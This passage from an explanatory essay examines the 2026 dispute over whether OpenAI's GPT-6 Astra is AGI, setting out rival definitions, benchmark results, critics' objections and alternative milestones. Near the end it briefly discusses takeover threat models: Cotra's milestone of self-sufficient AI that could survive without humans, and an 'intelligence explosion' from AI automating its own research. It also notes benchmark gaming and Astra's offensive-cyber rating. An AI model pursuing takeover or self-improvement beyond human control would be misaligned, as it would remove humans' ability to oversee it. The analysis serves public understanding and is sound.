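OpenAI was more careful, and its official account listed benchmark results without using the term AGI. On the day of Huang's post, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no laboratory could keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, because none had solved alignment and monitoring well enough. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. Three days after Huang's post, Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen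 Huang has declared* that investors didn't seem to care. Their apparent indifference is weak evidence about Astra, since share prices may already have reflected what investors expected the model to do.

### Earlier arguments that AGI had arrived

Three years before Astra, the computer scientists Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the same claim in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They argued that chatbots such as ChatGPT already had the property that matters, generality. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers are far faster and more reliable, but ENIAC could already follow loops and conditional instructions, so people could program it for many kinds of problem.

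Agüera y Arcas and Norvig counted five kinds of generality. The models covered almost any topic, did many kinds of task, handled images as well as text, and worked in dozens of languages. Users could also teach them a new task within a conversation by describing it or giving a few examples. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave this last ability special weight because it lets a model do things its designers never planned, whereas translation software from the 1970s could only translate, however much its engineers improved it.

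Agüera y Arcas has since offered an explanation of how training a model to predict the next word produced such breadth. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much wider abilities. In people, language is a separate faculty, and someone who loses it through brain damage may still be able to do mathematics or play chess, but he sees no such separation in language models.

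Computer scientists can state exactly what makes a computer general. With the right basic instructions and enough memory, it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Nobody has an equivalent result for intelligence, so the ENIAC comparison, though attractive, is incomplete. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that the models performed "competently" at nearly any information task that people can set in words and score, without saying how well a model must do to count as competent. They admitted that the models of 2023 invented court cases and got simple sums wrong.

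They also gave four reasons why people were reluctant to agree. Some distrusted the tests, which the two thought partly healthy. Others were committed to a rival theory of AI, wanted to keep something special for humans, or feared the economic consequences. If a critic with a rival theory predicts that a certain kind of machine won't pass a test, a machine can prove the critic wrong by passing it. But if the critic says a machine must also work in a particular way to count as AGI, no test result can meet that condition. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would reject the condition and improve the test instead.

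In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing test experiments.) General intelligence, they say, requires enough breadth and depth of ability, but not perfection or mastery of every field, because no person has either. It is fair not to demand more of a machine than of a person. But a lawyer who speaks no Finnish can take lessons and remember them next month, so a gap in a person's knowledge may matter less than the same gap in a machine that can't retain what it learns.

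Gary Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro replied in *Nature*. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus says that such claims confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. He says flexibility has always been central to the idea of AGI.

| Claim | System credited | Criterion given |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | Chatbots such as ChatGPT | Competence at a very wide range of tasks, including new ones |
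| Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, February 2026 | Language models of the time | Enough breadth and depth of ability |
| Huang, March 2026 | AI of the time | Building a billion-dollar company |
| Brockman, September 2026 | Probably GPT-6 Astra | None, beyond "most people's" threshold |
| Huang, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | None |

If the 2023 argument is right, AGI already existed three years before Huang's post. Astra could be the first AGI only under a stricter standard than breadth, and neither Huang nor Brockman specified one.

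### The AGI Society's assessment

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, published its assessment on 10 September. Since neither executive had named a test, it compared Astra's results with tests researchers had already proposed. It listed the imitation game, Wozniak's coffee test, Nilsson's employment test, a "robot student" test and several tests based on human psychology. It also included newer measures such as ARC-AGI, METR's time horizons, Google DeepMind's levels and the ten tasks in the bet between Marcus and Brundage. For abilities outside text, it pointed to research on Atari games, robots, automated laboratories and self-driving cars.

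Astra had direct results on only some of these. ARC Prize had tested it on ARC-AGI-3, where its score depended heavily on the memory software around it. OpenAI had reported 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages aren't comparable, because some tests are much harder than others, but they don't show a system that can do nearly every task it is given.

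The only evidence the AGI Society found on two of the oldest proposals, the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, came from earlier GPT models. A machine passes the Lovelace Test, proposed by Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci, if it creates something that its designers can't account for from the way they built it. This was hard when programmers wrote every rule. Large language models may pass too easily, because their developers can't fully explain how the models produce even routine text.

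An earlier model's results may not hold for a later one. GPT-4.5 convinced interrogators that it was human when it played a young introvert who used slang. Astra is more capable at most things, but its training may have made it less likely to deny being an AI. Only a new experiment could show whether it would also convince interrogators.

Nobody had directly tested Astra on other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence. No machine appears to have had a formal trial of the coffee test in unfamiliar homes, and nobody has tried a single system on the whole range of jobs that Nilsson had in mind.

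The AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with another's work. Within days of the two declarations, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that answers the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra found the proof. Astra only put it into checkable form and verified it, but people could easily have taken the result as evidence for the claims about Astra.

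The distinction matters because a claim of generality is about a single system. A chess program, a translator and a robot vacuum cleaner can do more tasks together than any of them can alone, but nobody would call the three together a general machine. The case is less clear when one model can use others. If Astra could send a hard problem to the stronger model and use the answer, a tester might reasonably treat the two as one system, provided that customers could use the same combination. In September they couldn't, because the stronger model was available only inside OpenAI.

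### The objections of other researchers

Marcus answered Huang within hours. According to *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, he wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester agreed that the post sounded like marketing but accused Marcus of raising his standard for AGI. Marcus had helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, yet he responded to Huang with the tasks from his bet with Brundage, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

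The charge is partly right, since Marcus has put his name to two standards and the bet is the harder one. But he and Brundage agreed on the bet's tasks in December 2024, ten months before *A Definition of AGI* came out and well before Astra, so he was returning to an old standard rather than inventing one to exclude the latest model. He also could not have quoted Astra's score under *A Definition of AGI*, which gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

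Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, made a testable prediction when he told Information Age that he would eat his hat if researchers didn't find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" at which Astra fails. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney saw "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". She argued that nobody can say Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by, and that a high score on a benchmark shows only that the model does well on that benchmark.

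Two veterans of AGI research were unconvinced for different reasons. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less and would still learn and reason better. This resembles Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency in learning, although Bach's standard is above the human level. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, had been using Astra. He found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. His first point is an odd test of AGI, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do, only faster, would satisfy many definitions.

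By October, some critics were questioning Astra's scores as well as the term AGI. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, independent researchers and benchmark makers warned that Astra's records relied on heavily optimised prompts. Such prompts can't fully explain its ARC-AGI-3 result, because Astra also scored far above earlier models when ARC Prize tested it in the standard setup.

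The most sweeping objection came on 9 October, when Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argued in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is mathematically impossible, whatever the scores. A computer program needs a model of whatever it is supposed to reproduce. They say nobody can build an adequate model of human intelligence, because people and their surroundings are "non-ergodic", meaning that averages over many past cases can mislead about how one case will develop.

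They illustrate this with a gamble. In every round, a player's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But someone who plays repeatedly will win about half the rounds, and a win and a loss multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a loss of about 5% a round. Almost every player eventually goes broke, although the average for the crowd keeps rising.

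Landgrebe and Smith conclude that a model trained on past data is not guaranteed to cope with an open-ended future. That is true, but it might still cope, as people often do when the future differs from the past they learned from. A machine also may not need to model human intelligence to match what people achieve with it. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov at chess without a model of his brain. Landgrebe and Smith would reply that chess is a closed game, unlike a conversation or a business.

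They dismiss benchmark results partly because of contamination. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. Several leading models could reproduce some of its answers from memory, which inflates scores. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some of these faults made the test reject correct programs, which lowers scores. The audit therefore shows that the test was unreliable, but not that models are worse than they seemed. Contamination also can't explain the Navier–Stokes proof, because no earlier solution existed for a model to memorise.

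### Which disagreements new data could end

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argued in June, before Astra's release, that better evidence about machines would not by itself end the argument over AGI. The paper draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who in 1956 described "essentially contested concepts", words such as "democracy" whose proper use people dispute endlessly, even when they are well informed and not confused. Two people who agree on every fact about a country may still disagree about whether it is democratic, because one is thinking of the influence of money on its elections and the other of the honest counting of votes. Each also wants the word to fit their own view, because calling a country democratic is praise.

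"General intelligence" has several of the same features. It is a form of praise, it has many parts that people can weigh differently, and new cases keep forcing people to reconsider it. Rival groups know that others use the term differently, and they take advantage of the difference. The paper leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions. One condition is that rivals agree on an example of the thing they are arguing about, as painters who disagree about art might all accept Rembrandt. For general intelligence, the obvious example is a human being, but people disagree about which human abilities make us a good example.

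To show how much depends on the definition, the author used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to judge one claim under five families of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported it. Google DeepMind's levels, psychological profiles and Chollet's learning efficiency did not, and there wasn't enough evidence about machines replacing workers to judge it under economic definitions. The author did the scoring alone, so another judge might reach different verdicts. But the author argues convincingly that these definitions describe different things rather than estimate the same quantity.

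The September disputes provide a check on the paper's prediction. Only some of them look easy to settle with new evidence.

| Disagreement | Evidence that would help | Would it end the dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Astra fails at things an eight-year-old can do | The same simple tasks for Astra and a group of children | Yes, once both sides agree whether physical tasks count |
| Whether high scores reflect real flexibility | Months of unfamiliar paid work without human correction | Largely |
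| Whether a system that has read most of the internet can be AGI | Records of training data and computing power | No; both sides already accept that models read far more than people |
| Whether breadth is enough, or the system must also match experts | None | No; this is a choice about the word |
| Whether machines can ever have general intelligence | Decades of success at open-ended work | Perhaps not, for someone who rejects every test |

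The paper's prediction therefore holds for part of the argument. Walsh and Marcus have made claims that experiments could refute. Bach's complaint is also partly factual, because a laboratory could build a model that learns well from a small library, and he might then accept that model. But no experiment can decide between Agüera y Arcas, who thinks breadth is enough, and someone who also requires expert performance.

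The comparison with democracy may still be too pessimistic, because new data could make the choice of definition unimportant even though it can't show which one is right. People argue about AGI now partly because current systems meet some definitions and not others. These systems are very broad, superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. If a later system beat 99% of adults in every mental faculty, learned any office job in a few days, ran a profitable business for years and made coffee in strangers' kitchens, it would meet nearly every definition, and most people would stop caring which one was correct. Similarly, people disagree about whether a man with thinning hair is bald, but not about a man with no hair.

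A few people would still object, such as those who think only a conscious being can be intelligent. Machines' abilities may also stay uneven for a long time, with new strengths appearing faster than old weaknesses disappear. The definitions would continue to conflict until that changed.

### Keeping the word and stating the definition

One response is to keep using the term but define it each time. *A Definition of AGI* does this with a list of abilities, a group of people to compare the machine with, and a score. Someone who disagrees can say which of these is wrong. If Huang had written that Astra scored 96% on a specific, named test and had also named the tester, other people could have tried to repeat the result.

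The difficulty is that the definition gets lost as people repeat the claim. In March, Huang's remark depended on an unusual idea of AGI, but "we've achieved AGI" is short enough for a headline without it. A company can also look for a definition that its product already meets. Suppose there are ten published definitions, and a system that isn't really general has a 10% chance of meeting each by luck. If those chances were independent, the system would meet at least one of them with a probability of

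1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

Real definitions overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a company should still choose its definition before it sees the result. It could name the definition and an outside tester before it trains a model.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* would also ask who wrote a definition, who profits from the answer, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it and who may change the rules. These questions don't show whether the definition is good, but they would have drawn attention to the fact that the clearest declaration of AGI came from a supplier of the chips.

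### Replacing it with specific milestones

Cotra tries to avoid the term AGI, because in the era of language models it "practically begs to be watered down". Her preferred milestone is a population of AI systems that could survive and keep growing without any humans. She chose it because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and machines that still needed people to repair their power stations would destroy themselves if they killed everyone. People with other concerns would need other milestones. An education minister, for example, might want to know when AI can teach a child to read without a teacher in the room.

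Her milestone brings out disagreements that the word AGI hides, since two people can both say "AGI is here" and expect very different things to happen next. At the start of 2026, Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. She expects that many people who say we already have AGI would find that forecast crazy.

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues made a related argument in 2025, urging AI researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal and to pursue more specific goals. They said the term gives a false impression of agreement about the field's purpose.

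OpenAI's launch shows how a specific milestone can work. Astra was the first model the company placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Axios, this means that it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. That description also leaves room for argument, for example over how well protected a system has to be, but the rating led OpenAI to delay the release for more safety tests and limit the strongest cybersecurity features to a small group of trusted testers. Brockman's statement that the AGI era had begun did not affect who could use the model.

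Specific milestones also have drawbacks. Different systems might pass the cybersecurity test, teach children and run a factory, so meeting all three milestones would not show that a single system could do all three, as "general" was supposed to imply. New milestones also become hard to judge. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the work of maintaining itself, a few humans still help, and nobody knows whether the AI could manage without them.

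### Doubting that any threshold matters

A third group of researchers thinks that looking for a better threshold is a mistake, because crossing one would change little by itself. They contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb, which plainly worked when it was tested and affected a war within weeks. A new AI model gives no such clear sign of success, and its effects take longer because firms have to redesign their work around it, train staff and satisfy regulators. With electricity, this took decades. A system's effects also depend on what people allow it to do. A model that could manage a hospital perfectly has no power over patients until somebody puts it in charge. On this view, a declaration of AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to act differently right away.

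The main counterargument is that one ability could speed up all the others. If AI could do the work of AI researchers, it could help build a better AI, which would do the research faster. Cotra expects that a self-sufficient AI population would quickly train much more capable systems this way, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not prevent this, because AI companies would use the technology themselves and are already trying to automate their own research.

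How sharp the change would be depends on what can't be automated. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, eight for planning and programming and two for running experiments on a limited supply of chips. If AI makes the planning and programming ten times faster, the project takes 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 weeks, so research is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if planning and programming took no time, the experiments would still take two weeks, so research could be at most five times as fast. Those who expect an explosion reply that a clever enough AI would find experiments that need fewer chips, which would shorten the two weeks as well.

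Laboratories could help settle this by publishing how long their projects take and what delays them. The answer wouldn't depend on whether the AI doing the research is AGI, because a system might improve its successor every month and still be unable to comfort a patient or fix a roof. A system as broadly capable as an ordinary graduate might also be no use in a leading laboratory.
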